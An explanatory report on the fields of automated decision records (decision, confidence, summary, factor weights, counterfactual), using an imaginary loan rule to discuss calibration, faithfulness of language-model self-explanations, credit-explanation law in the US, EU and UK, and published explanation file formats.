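# Structured explanations of automated decisions: decision, confidence, summary, weighted factors and counterfactual

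## What a decision record contains and what each field claims

An automated decision system takes data about a case and returns an outcome, such as whether to lend, which department should handle a customer's message, or whether two catalogue entries describe the same product. Some systems also return a confidence figure, a short written summary, a list of the factors that counted and their weights, and a counterfactual, which states how the case would have had to differ for the outcome to change. The outcome and these four additions are the five fields of a *decision record*. A *decision schema* specifies which fields a record has and what values they may take.

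Here is a complete record for a refused loan. It is in JSON, a plain-text format of named values that programs and people can read.

```json
{
  "decision": "refused",
  "confidence": 0.80,
  "summary": "The application scored 320 points, 40 short of the 360 needed. The main reason is high debt relative to income.",
  "factors": [
    {"name": "debt_to_income_ratio", "value": 40, "weight": -160},
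    {"name": "income_thousands", "value": 30, "weight": 60},
    {"name": "years_in_job", "value": 2, "weight": 20}
  ],
  "counterfactual": {
    "change": {"debt_to_income_ratio": 30},
    "decision": "approved"
  }
}
```

The lender is imaginary, and it scores every applicant by one rule:

points = 400 + 2 × income in thousands of euros − 4 × debt-to-income ratio in percent + 10 × years in the job

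Approval requires 360 points. This applicant earns 30,000 euros, spends 40 percent of it on debt payments and has held the job for 2 years. The score is therefore 400 + 60 − 160 + 20 = 320. The rule is simple enough that readers can check most of the record by hand.

### The five fields

The **decision** field is true because the rule, applied to these inputs, gives a refusal. It would be false if staff had overridden the score and the record still showed the rule's outcome. An applicant can have a serious complaint even when the field is true, because the rule may be unfair or the inputs may be wrong. With a debt ratio of 28, for example, the score would have been 368 and the lender would have approved. The applicant can spot a wrong input here only because the factor list includes the values as well as the weights.

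**Confidence** is much harder to define. The scoring rule contains no probabilities, so the 0.80 must come from somewhere else, and it could mean at least three things. It could be the chance of default, based on four in five past borrowers with about 320 points having failed to repay. It could be the chance that the decision is right. For a refusal, these two may be the same, if "right" means that the applicant would have defaulted. For an approval, one falls as the other rises, so a very safe applicant would get 0.05 for default and 0.95 for a right decision. Or it could be how often repeated runs give the same decision. A language model may answer differently each time, so a developer can run it ten times and report that eight of the runs refused. The scoring rule would always get 1.00 on that measure, even for a doubtful loan.

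Confidence measured by agreement between runs can also differ from the confidence expressed in a model's wording. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a question about how to bring on a sneeze, which the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered correctly and in the same way on every run. The score based on agreement was high, but the answers contained hedges such as "not completely confident", and a score based on the wording was much lower.

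A developer who has settled on one meaning still has to choose a formula. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) examines two typed decision models, systems that take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option. Suppose such a model gives "refuse" 0.8 and "approve" 0.2. One formula takes the largest probability, 0.80. Another rescales it so that an even split counts as zero: with *k* options and a largest probability *p*, confidence is (*kp* − 1)/(*k* − 1), here 0.60. A third starts from the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and gives 0.28. One of the models, Jev, returns 0.60 as its confidence. The other, Laya, returns 0.28 as its confidence and 0.80 under another name. A program that acts alone above 0.75 and passes everything else to a person would act alone if it read 0.80 but not if it read 0.60 or 0.28, although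 all three come from the same probabilities.

No single case can show that a confidence of 0.80 is false. The usual standard is *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. Brom stresses that calibration is a property of groups. Among all decisions with a confidence of 0.80, about 80 percent should be right. Calibration is harder to check for loan refusals, because the lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

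A **factor weight** is a number for how much one input counted towards the decision, and it too has three common meanings. The figures in the last column below are invented examples of what a language model returns when asked how much each factor mattered.

| Factor | Coefficient | Contribution in this case | Stated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | −4 per percentage point | −160 | 0.5 |
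| Income | +2 per thousand euros | +60 | 0.4 |
| Years in the job | +10 per year | +20 | 0.1 |

A factor's coefficient is part of the rule and is the same for every applicant. In a rule like this one, multiplying the coefficient by the applicant's value gives the factor's contribution in that case. Coefficients and contributions can rank the factors in opposite orders. Years in the job, for example, has the largest coefficient but the smallest contribution. Coefficients also change with the units. If income were measured in single euros, its coefficient would be 0.002, but its contribution would still be 60. The weights in the record above are contributions, which a reader can check by adding them to the fixed 400 points to get 320. They are measured from a value of zero, and a different *baseline*, the reference case against which a contribution is measured, would give different numbers.

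The stated importance is not constrained by any such sum. Testing a *reported weight* of 0.5 requires estimating the *revealed weight* by changing the debt ratio across many cases and measuring how much the decisions change.

All three kinds of number describe the model, which is not quite the same as describing why a person was refused. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model on 32,581 loan applications in which an earlier default on the applicant's file ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs by calculated importance. That input added little because another input, the loan grade, already reflected past defaults. A notice based on those weights would omit the earlier default. It would be accurate about the model but, as Pratama and Tseng remark, could still mislead about the decision.

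The **summary** puts some of this into words, which can introduce kinds of error that numbers cannot. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every factor it mentions was supplied, that the direction it gives for each matches the sign of the weight, and that the heaviest factor appears. The loan summary passes all three checks, but the word "high" is a judgement that the scoring rule does not contain, and nobody can check it without knowing what counts as normal.

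The **counterfactual** field comes from a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They also use a loan as an example. The bank refused because the applicant's income was £30,000, and it would have lent if the income had been £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual says that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score with other values. Ideally the change is as small as possible, which they call the closest possible world. The field therefore claims both *validity*, meaning that the altered input changes the decision when the system runs again, and *minimality*, meaning that no smaller change would have changed it. In this report's example, the counterfactual is valid because a debt ratio of 30 gives exactly 360 points, and minimal because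 a ratio of 31 leaves the applicant four points short.

The counterfactual is one of several. A higher income or a longer time in the job would also reach 360, and whoever designs the record decides which of these the applicant sees. The definition also doesn't account for how changing one input affects another. A pay rise would raise income and lower the debt ratio, so the applicant would need a smaller rise than a calculation on income alone suggests. The counterfactual holds only for the present rule. Whether the applicant has *recourse*, a change within their power that will reverse the decision, depends on their circumstances and on the lender keeping that rule.

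### Three sources for the same field

Nothing in the JSON shows where a value came from. There are three possibilities, and a single record may mix them.

A developer can read a factor's weight directly from a transparent model. This works for the loan weights because the rule is public, the arithmetic is exact, and each weight is the quantity that the lender added up. It also works for logistic regression, a standard credit-scoring method, where the contributions add up to the logarithm of the odds of default. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that the claim that a model is interpretable by design must be verified. It gives the example of attention, a component of language models that researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on it.

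When a model is too complex to read, software can estimate a factor's weight by changing the inputs, running the model again and recording how the output changes. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*. SHAP, the most common software for calculating weights, works this way. The estimate can take a great many runs.

The third source is the language model that made the decision. Its explanation, usually written in the same response as the decision, is called a *self-explanation*. Self-explanations are attractive because they usually need no extra call to the model, while post-hoc methods need a new call for every altered input. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked language models whether two product records matched, and had them return one JSON object with a yes or no, a score for each attribute and a counterfactual.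 The prompt explained what the scores should represent but not how to arrive at them. When they asked the models afterwards what procedure they had followed, different models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

A confidence figure can vary considerably with its source. On multiple-choice questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the confidence that language models stated in words with the confidence calculated from the probabilities they gave to their answers. The stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average.

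Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, produced the clearest case of look-alike records. They trained two credit models on 39,239 consumer loans with 24 factors each, then asked three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded) for a ranked list of factors in JSON. In one condition, the prompt contained the ranking calculated from the credit model, and the language model just had to return it. The only error in 3,000 outputs was a factor name with "months" in place of "years". In another condition, the prompt gave the applicant's data, the predicted chance of default and the actual outcome, but no ranking, and the language model had to name the top four factors. For the logistic regression, the language models named between 6 and 20 percent of the correct factors on average, while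 picking four of the 24 at random would find about 17 percent. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the best language model's result to 52 percent.

Geng and colleagues used zero as the baseline for measuring contributions to the logistic regression, and another baseline might have put other factors in the top four. But their other credit model, with weights from SHAP, gave similar results of 10 to 23 percent without worked examples. A reader with one list from each condition would see the same format and the same sensible factor names, even though one list is copied from a calculation and the other is close to a guess.

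### Who reads the record

A decision record has four kinds of reader, each with different needs. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the affected person: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what would have to change to get a different result. A reviewer, such as a loan officer who can overrule the system, wants to know whether this decision is likely to be wrong. An auditor examines thousands of records to check whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decisions. Software reads the decision and the confidence to take the next step, and doesn't need prose. *General Decision Models* (2026), which compares systems built for such use, has an answer format with fields for the choice, the confidence and the probability of every option, and its prompt forbids explanations.

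Standards bodies accept that no single explanation serves everyone. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) said this in a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the technical specification from the international bodies ISO/IEC (2025) organises its methods around the objectives of different stakeholders. The final NIST report (2021) also distinguishes two easily confused demands: users must be able to understand an explanation, and the explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

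### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* to the degree that it matches what produced the decision, and *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Pratama and Tseng give an example of a reason that is plausible but unfaithful. A 34-year-old applicant asked for 92,000 dollars, a full year's income, to fund a business venture, and the credit model put the chance of default at 94 percent. They gave the main calculated weights to phi-2, a small language model, and asked for two or three sentences. Its explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and home ownership status, and said the venture purpose raised it further. A loan officer would probably find nothing odd in this, but according to the calculated weights, age, income and the venture purpose had all lowered the risk. The size of the loan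 had raised the risk most, and the explanation did not mention it.

This is one case with one small model, and Pratama and Tseng do not estimate a failure rate from it. Some of the calculated weights are also unreliable, as the weight for income was positive about as often as it was negative across applicants. The missing loan amount is harder to excuse. Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2 relied on common beliefs about credit. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reaches a similar view on other financial data, where the directions that language models reported seemed to follow what the factor names suggest.

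Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached reasons for the model's actual grounds. The judge cannot detect the mistake by reading more carefully, because detecting it requires knowing how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.

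An explanation can also help readers make better decisions without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

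Arithmetic is enough to check whether an explanation of the loan rule is faithful. Nobody can directly observe a language model's decision process, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. A common one is to delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such a test in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which cases. The confidence field is little help in finding the cases where explanations are faithful. Brom ran a deletion test on single decisions and found at most a weak correlation, 0.38, between a decision's probability and the faithfulness of its explanation.

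## What laws and courts require an explanation to say

United States law requires a lender to tell an applicant the main reasons for a refusal. European Union law requires an intelligible account of how the lender or a credit agency used the applicant's data, and the EU's highest court has accepted that a counterfactual may be enough. None of the laws discussed here requires a lender to send a refused applicant a confidence figure or a complete decision record.

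### United States: the principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person or a program decides. A lender that turns down a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In the example record's summary, the sentence that gives the score and the shortfall would not meet this requirement by itself, but the sentence that names high debt relative to income would.

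The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with credit. This faithfulness requirement would rule out the phi-2 explanation described earlier, which left out the size of the loan.

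The commentary otherwise requires little detail. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A notice can therefore comply by listing a few factor names, with no values, weights or directions.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or among all applicants. The choice can change the reasons, as these invented averages for the imaginary lender show.

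| Factor | This applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | −160 | −128 | 32 | −144 | 16 |
| Income | 60 | 60 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| Years in the job | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

A lender that gave only one reason would name debt under one method and income under the other. Each answer would be accurate for its baseline, but the applicant could not tell which baseline the lender had used.

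Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the reasons they give for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages, so a record listing only the scored factors would be incomplete.

A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain only the score, so the lender must still give its reasons for the refusal. The score is the closest these rules come to a confidence figure, but it rates the borrower rather than the reliability of the decision.

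In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex algorithms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they barred lenders from arguing that a model is too complex to explain. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, a notice from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but saying it has decided not to enforce or rely on the documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using them in litigation.

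The withdrawal changed neither the Act nor Regulation B, so a lender that uses a complex model must still give specific and accurate reasons. But the federal regulator has withdrawn its statement that complexity is no excuse. Some states are adding their own requirements. Colorado, for example, will require explanations of consequential decisions, including those outside credit, from 1 January 2027.

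### European Union: the procedure actually applied

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, and scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

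They also argued about the word "solely". A credit agency often calculates the score while a bank makes the decision, so the agency could say that it decided nothing and the bank could say that its decision was not solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a case about the German credit agency of that name. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) summarises the ruling as applying Article 22 to an outside agency's score if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency can therefore owe an explanation even when the lender issued the refusal.

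*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, concerned the content of that explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

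An expert for the Vienna court said CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The expert also recommended giving her the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of its result, but it did not adopt this list. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a form that lets the person understand which of their data it used, even if the system is complex. Handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

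The word "complex" suggests that a simple formula could be enough. The loan rule in the worked example fits on one line, and a lender that sent it with the applicant's own values might well satisfy the Court. The phrase "actually applied" is stricter and, read literally, excludes a fluent explanation that a language model wrote without access to the procedure that produced the score.

The judgment allows a company to explain a decision with a counterfactual but does not require it. Under the judgment, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Telling the example applicant that a debt ratio of 30 would have led to approval is one such explanation. The Court did not require the variation to be the smallest that would change the result, or one that the person could make. A company could perhaps comply by telling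 CK that she would have passed had she been ten years older, which would give her no way to change the result.

The Court also did not settle whether people must receive factor weights. Górski reports that earlier opinions differed. The Advocate General in *SCHUFA*, whose advice does not bind the Court, wanted companies to disclose both the overall weights and the reasons for the particular result. An Amsterdam appeal court had required only the overall weights, which correspond roughly to the coefficients in the loan rule. After the 2025 judgment, coefficients alone seem insufficient, because the explanation must cover the result as well as the mechanism.

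Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that objects this way must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person sees. The Court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

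From 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive will give borrowers a more specific right to ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. Borrowers can also express a view and ask for a review. Górski points out that the directive applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, whereas the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions. A bank that uses automated processing would therefore owe this explanation even if its staff make the final decision. The directive does not define "logic", and Górski thinks it could mean anything from a general description of the system to the reasons for one result.

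### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by an organisation's decision based on a high-risk system's output can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if a human takes the final decision.

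Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 would matter more to a rejected job applicant, especially if the recruiter used the system's ranking but did not rely on it alone.

The date from which Article 86 applies is open to dispute. Article 113 of the original Act set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and gave Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, no separate date. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the Chapter III duties for Annex III high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. If the postponement affects only Chapter III, Article 86 already applies. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is also in Chapter III, so an organisation could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. People can rely on the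 right from that date but may have to argue for it before then.

### United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may take significant decisions by solely automated means in more circumstances than before, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human has a meaningful part in it. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not explicitly require this information to include factors or a counterfactual. People also still have the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment but need not follow it.

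More detail is available in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute. It is not a statutory code. It lists six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
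- **Data:** what data the organisation used and how.
- **Fairness:** what it did to avoid bias.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure.
- **Impact:** how it considered the effects on the person and on society.

The summary and factors in a decision record can supply the rationale and some of the data explanation. Accuracy across many cases is related to confidence, but it does not show how likely one decision is to be right. The record has no fields for responsibility, fairness or impact, so an organisation following the guidance would need to send other documents with it.

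### The requirements by field

| Rule | Decision | Confidence | Summary | Weighted factors | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Yes | No | Specific reasons, which can be very short | Names of the principal factors, without weights | No |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), after the 2025 judgment | Explanation of the result | No | Intelligible account of procedure and principles | Which personal data counted; no rule on weights | Optional, and may be sufficient |
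| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Effects of the processing on the decision | No | Clear and comprehensible explanation | The logic; no rule on weights | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | No | Clear and meaningful explanation | No rule on weights | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information about the decision | No | No set content; guidance recommends plain reasons | Guidance recommends an account of the data | No |

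### Whether a lawful explanation helps the applicant

Górski argues that technical explanations can formally satisfy these rules and still leave the applicant no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Factor weights and similar tools help developers find faults in a model, but an applicant may not know what to do with the same output. He wants lenders to justify their decisions as well as explain them. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, and cannot merely report that an expert witness favoured one side. Nobody expects the judge to describe the mental processes behind the verdict. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

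The example record would fall short of it. The applicant learns that debt took 160 points off the score, but not why the lender deducts four points for each percentage point or why it requires a score of 360.

Górski's empirical support is weaker than his argument. Much of it comes from studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers struggled with the output of explanation software, such as passages of text with the influential words marked. A borrower reading a list of three factors has an easier task. His remedy is also risky, because a justification can be plausible without accurately describing how the decision was made. He suggests that language models could write the justifications. He acknowledges that they sometimes present false information as fact, and proposes to support them with a layer of logical rules. Even a well-argued letter would be inadequate under the 2025 judgment if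 it described a procedure other than the one actually applied.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) argues that the law typically concerns an explanation's content and a reasonable level of clarity, and leaves its presentation to each organisation. A legal expert on the team grouped the AI Act's requirements by who receives the explanation and what it covers. The team then translated them into criteria for an explanation method's faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and ranked methods by their potential to comply. On this view, a bank can calculate an explanation with such a method and then put it into plain words, which would address part of Górski's complaint. But the ranking does not test whether applicants understand the result.

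Even plain words may not be enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a bank that gives a refused applicant a correct counterfactual from a complex model. The applicant will naturally assume that a slightly larger improvement would also bring approval. This is true under the loan rule, where every further cut in the debt ratio adds points, but a complex model may approve at a ratio of 30 and refuse at 29. The paper proposes adding an "explanation card" to the counterfactual. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) would instead restrict fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret, though he accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate.

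A different objection concerns applicants who think the refusal was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, where the applicant accepts the decision and changes something, from contesting the decision. It defines the correct decision as approval whenever the true probability of repayment, given the applicant's characteristics, exceeds the lender's threshold. The actual decision relies on an estimated probability and recorded characteristics, either of which may be wrong.

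A counterfactual does little to expose such an error. Suppose the lender refuses someone with 359 points and approves an almost identical applicant with 360. If such similar people should get the same answer, one of the decisions is mistaken, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly conclude that two common post-hoc methods, LIME and Anchors, can reveal an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but that this is not sufficient reason to overturn the decision itself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, but proposes to modify them rather than abandon them.

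Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision: a wrong value in the applicant's file, a relevant fact that the model did not take into account, and disagreement among models that the data support equally well. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment supports their argument for wrong values, because it places the right to check one's data in the opening sentence of Article 15(1) of the GDPR, separate from the right to an explanation. The GDPR also gives people a right to have errors corrected. For finding and correcting errors, the values in the factor list are more useful than the weights.

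## Published file formats for explanations of decisions

The laws in the previous section let each organisation choose how to lay out an explanation, and developers and researchers have published several formats. None of the five described here has a place for all five fields of a decision record. Three record where the input data came from, but the documentation for the five formats mentions no required field for the source of a factor weight.

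### Reason codes in PMML

The Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML) is a format for moving a predictive model from one program to another. It uses XML, in which named tags surround each value. The Data Mining Group, an industry body, publishes it. *PMML 4.3* and *PMML 4.4.1* both include a `Scorecard` element for rules that add up points, like the one in the loan example.

A scorecard consists of *characteristics*, such as age, and each characteristic has one or more *attributes*, such as the range 30 to 39. The program finds the attribute that fits the applicant, takes its partial score, and adds up the partial scores. In the loan rule, the fixed 400 points would go into a field called `initialScore`, and the debt ratio would look like this:

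```xml
<Characteristic name="debtScore" reasonCode="DEBT" baselineScore="-128">
  <Attribute>
    <True/>
    <ComplexPartialScore>
      <Apply function="*">
        <Constant>-4</Constant>
        <FieldRef field="debt_to_income_ratio"/>
      </Apply>
    </ComplexPartialScore>
  </Attribute>
</Characteristic>
```

The `reasonCode` is a short standard label that identifies a reason for refusal. The lender translates the code into a sentence elsewhere, so it can reword its letters without changing the model. A developer can assign one code to the whole characteristic or a separate code to each range. With separate codes, a slightly high debt ratio and a very high one could lead to different letters.

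The program compares the applicant's points with the `baselineScore`, which here is the invented average near the pass mark from the previous section. The `baselineMethod` field records how the developer chose that score, and can be `max`, `min`, `mean`, `neutral` or `other`. An average over all applicants is a `mean`, while an average near the pass mark would have to go under `other`. The choice of baseline can change the top reason, as the two sets of averages for the imaginary lender showed. A scorecard doesn't return the method, so an auditor with the model file can look it up but the applicant can't.

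DMG recommends four steps for ranking the reasons:

1. Set a total of zero for every reason code.
2. For each characteristic, subtract the applicant's partial score from the baseline. (If low scores are good, subtract the baseline from the partial score instead.)
3. Add the difference to the total for that characteristic's code.
4. Sort the codes by their totals, largest first.

DMG's own example is a person of 25 who works in engineering and has an income of 500. The overall score is 29.

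| Characteristic | Code | Baseline | Partial score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | RC2 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Department | RC1 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Income | RC3 | 10 | 26 | −16 |

The top reason is RC2, followed by RC1. The file sets the number of reasons at three, but the income was above its baseline and cannot explain a low score, so DMG repeats RC1 in third place. A lender that printed all three would give the applicant the same reason twice.

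Step 3 is there because several characteristics can share a code, but it can let one characteristic cancel out another. If department and income both used RC1, the total for RC1 would be 16 − 16 = 0, and the good income would hide the department shortfall. US lenders should be careful about sharing codes because they may not leave out a principal reason.

A scorecard can return a decision if the developer adds a formula for it, such as "approve at 360 or more". It cannot return a probability or a confidence figure, according to the table of permitted outputs in DMG's *PMML 4.3*. It returns the reason codes in order but without the points behind them, which is enough for a notice under Regulation B.

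A file can follow the format and still be wrong, as DMG's example is. According to its table of scores, an income of up to 1,000 should score 0.03 × income + 11, so an income of 800 should score 35. But the file lists a fixed score of 26 before that formula, and a program must use the first attribute that fits, so it would give 26. DMG also miscalculates the average it uses to illustrate a `mean` baseline, giving 8.39 when the figures beside it average 8.11.

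### Intervals and alternatives in Calibrated Explanations

PMML reason codes look only at what counted against the applicant. Calibrated Explanations' *Explanation Schema v1*, the JSON format of a software library for explaining predictions, also covers what would happen if an input were different. Suppose the lender replaced its points rule with a model that estimates the chance of default, and refused everyone above 0.50. An explanation might then look like this, with invented numbers:

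```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0.0",
  "task": "classification",
  "index": 0,
  "explanation_type": "alternative",
  "prediction": {"predict": 0.80, "low": 0.72, "high": 0.87},
  "rules": [
    {
      "feature": 0,
      "rule": "debt_to_income_ratio <= 30",
      "rule_prediction": {"predict": 0.42, "low": 0.31, "high": 0.55},
      "feature_value": 40,
      "is_conjunctive": false
    }
  ]
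}
```

The `explanation_type` is either `factual` or `alternative`. In a factual explanation, each `rule` is a condition that the applicant meets, and its `rule_weight` is a factor weight. In an alternative explanation, the `rule` is a condition that the applicant does not meet, and `rule_prediction` is what the model would predict if they did. A program that ignored the type could wrongly report that this applicant has a debt ratio of 30 or less. The top-level `prediction` is always for the real applicant, so a reader can compare it with `rule_prediction`.

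The most useful idea in the format is to give a `low` and a `high` value with every prediction and every factual weight. In the first section's decision record, a debt ratio of 30 would bring approval, with no stated uncertainty. In the record above, a ratio of 30 or less lowers the best estimate to 0.42, but the interval extends to 0.55, which is above the lender's limit. An honest letter would therefore describe approval as likely rather than certain.

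The schema has no field for the decision itself, so a reader must know the limit of 0.50 to work it out. It also doesn't require an alternative to be valid or minimal, so an entry in `rules` may not be a counterfactual in Wachter and colleagues' sense.

The library's developers describe the fields in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which fields a JSON file must have and what types of value they may hold. The schema does not check that `low` is below `high`. The library checks this when it saves a file, but a file from another program could have the two values reversed and still pass the schema's checks. An optional `provenance` field is for recording the library version, the date and the program that produced the explanation, but the schema doesn't check its contents.

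### One record for the whole decision process

A model's output is often only one stage of a decision. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the "Fragmented Trace Problem", in which one program logs the model's prediction, another logs the business rules that applied to it, and a third logs the health of the system. Laws and governance standards list what to record but don't define a format. An investigator who wants to know why a lender refused one applicant may have to match up several logs that share no case number.

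His Decision Event Schema, also written in JSON Schema, puts everything into a single record. It has one group of fields for each of six ways in which records lose value over time.

| Field group | Main contents | Problem it should resist |
|---|---|---|
| `decision_context` | Inputs, with their sources and versions | The log no longer matches the real inputs |
| `decision_logic` | Rules or model used, prediction, final output | The live system changes and the log does not |
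| `decision_boundary` | Other systems that supply or use the decision | Gaps open up as more systems join |
| `decision_quality_indicators` | Confidence, data quality, level of risk | Quality measures lapse under pressure |
| `human_override_record` | Original and new output, who changed it and why | Overrides become routine and nobody notices them |
| `temporal_metadata` | Time, sequence number, hash | The result of a decision appears only much later |

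The override fields show when staff have overruled the score. The `output` field holds the final decision, and `original_output` holds what the system would have decided. If a person overrules a program, the record must also contain their role and reason.

Each record contains a *hash*, a short code calculated from the record's contents, along with the hash of the record before it. Changing or adding to an old record breaks this chain of hashes, so new information goes into a separate record with the same `decision_id`. A lender could use such a record for factor weights calculated after the decision, although Solozobov does not propose this.

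Solozobov's schema has no fields for factor weights or a counterfactual. The `output_alternatives` field lists other outputs the system considered, not inputs that would have changed the result. For machine-learning models, Solozobov accepts that the record shows only inputs and outputs, and that a company would need other methods to meet the GDPR's requirement for meaningful information. The confidence fields are better than most. They show when each component was last calibrated, but they don't specify which of the several meanings of confidence the number has.

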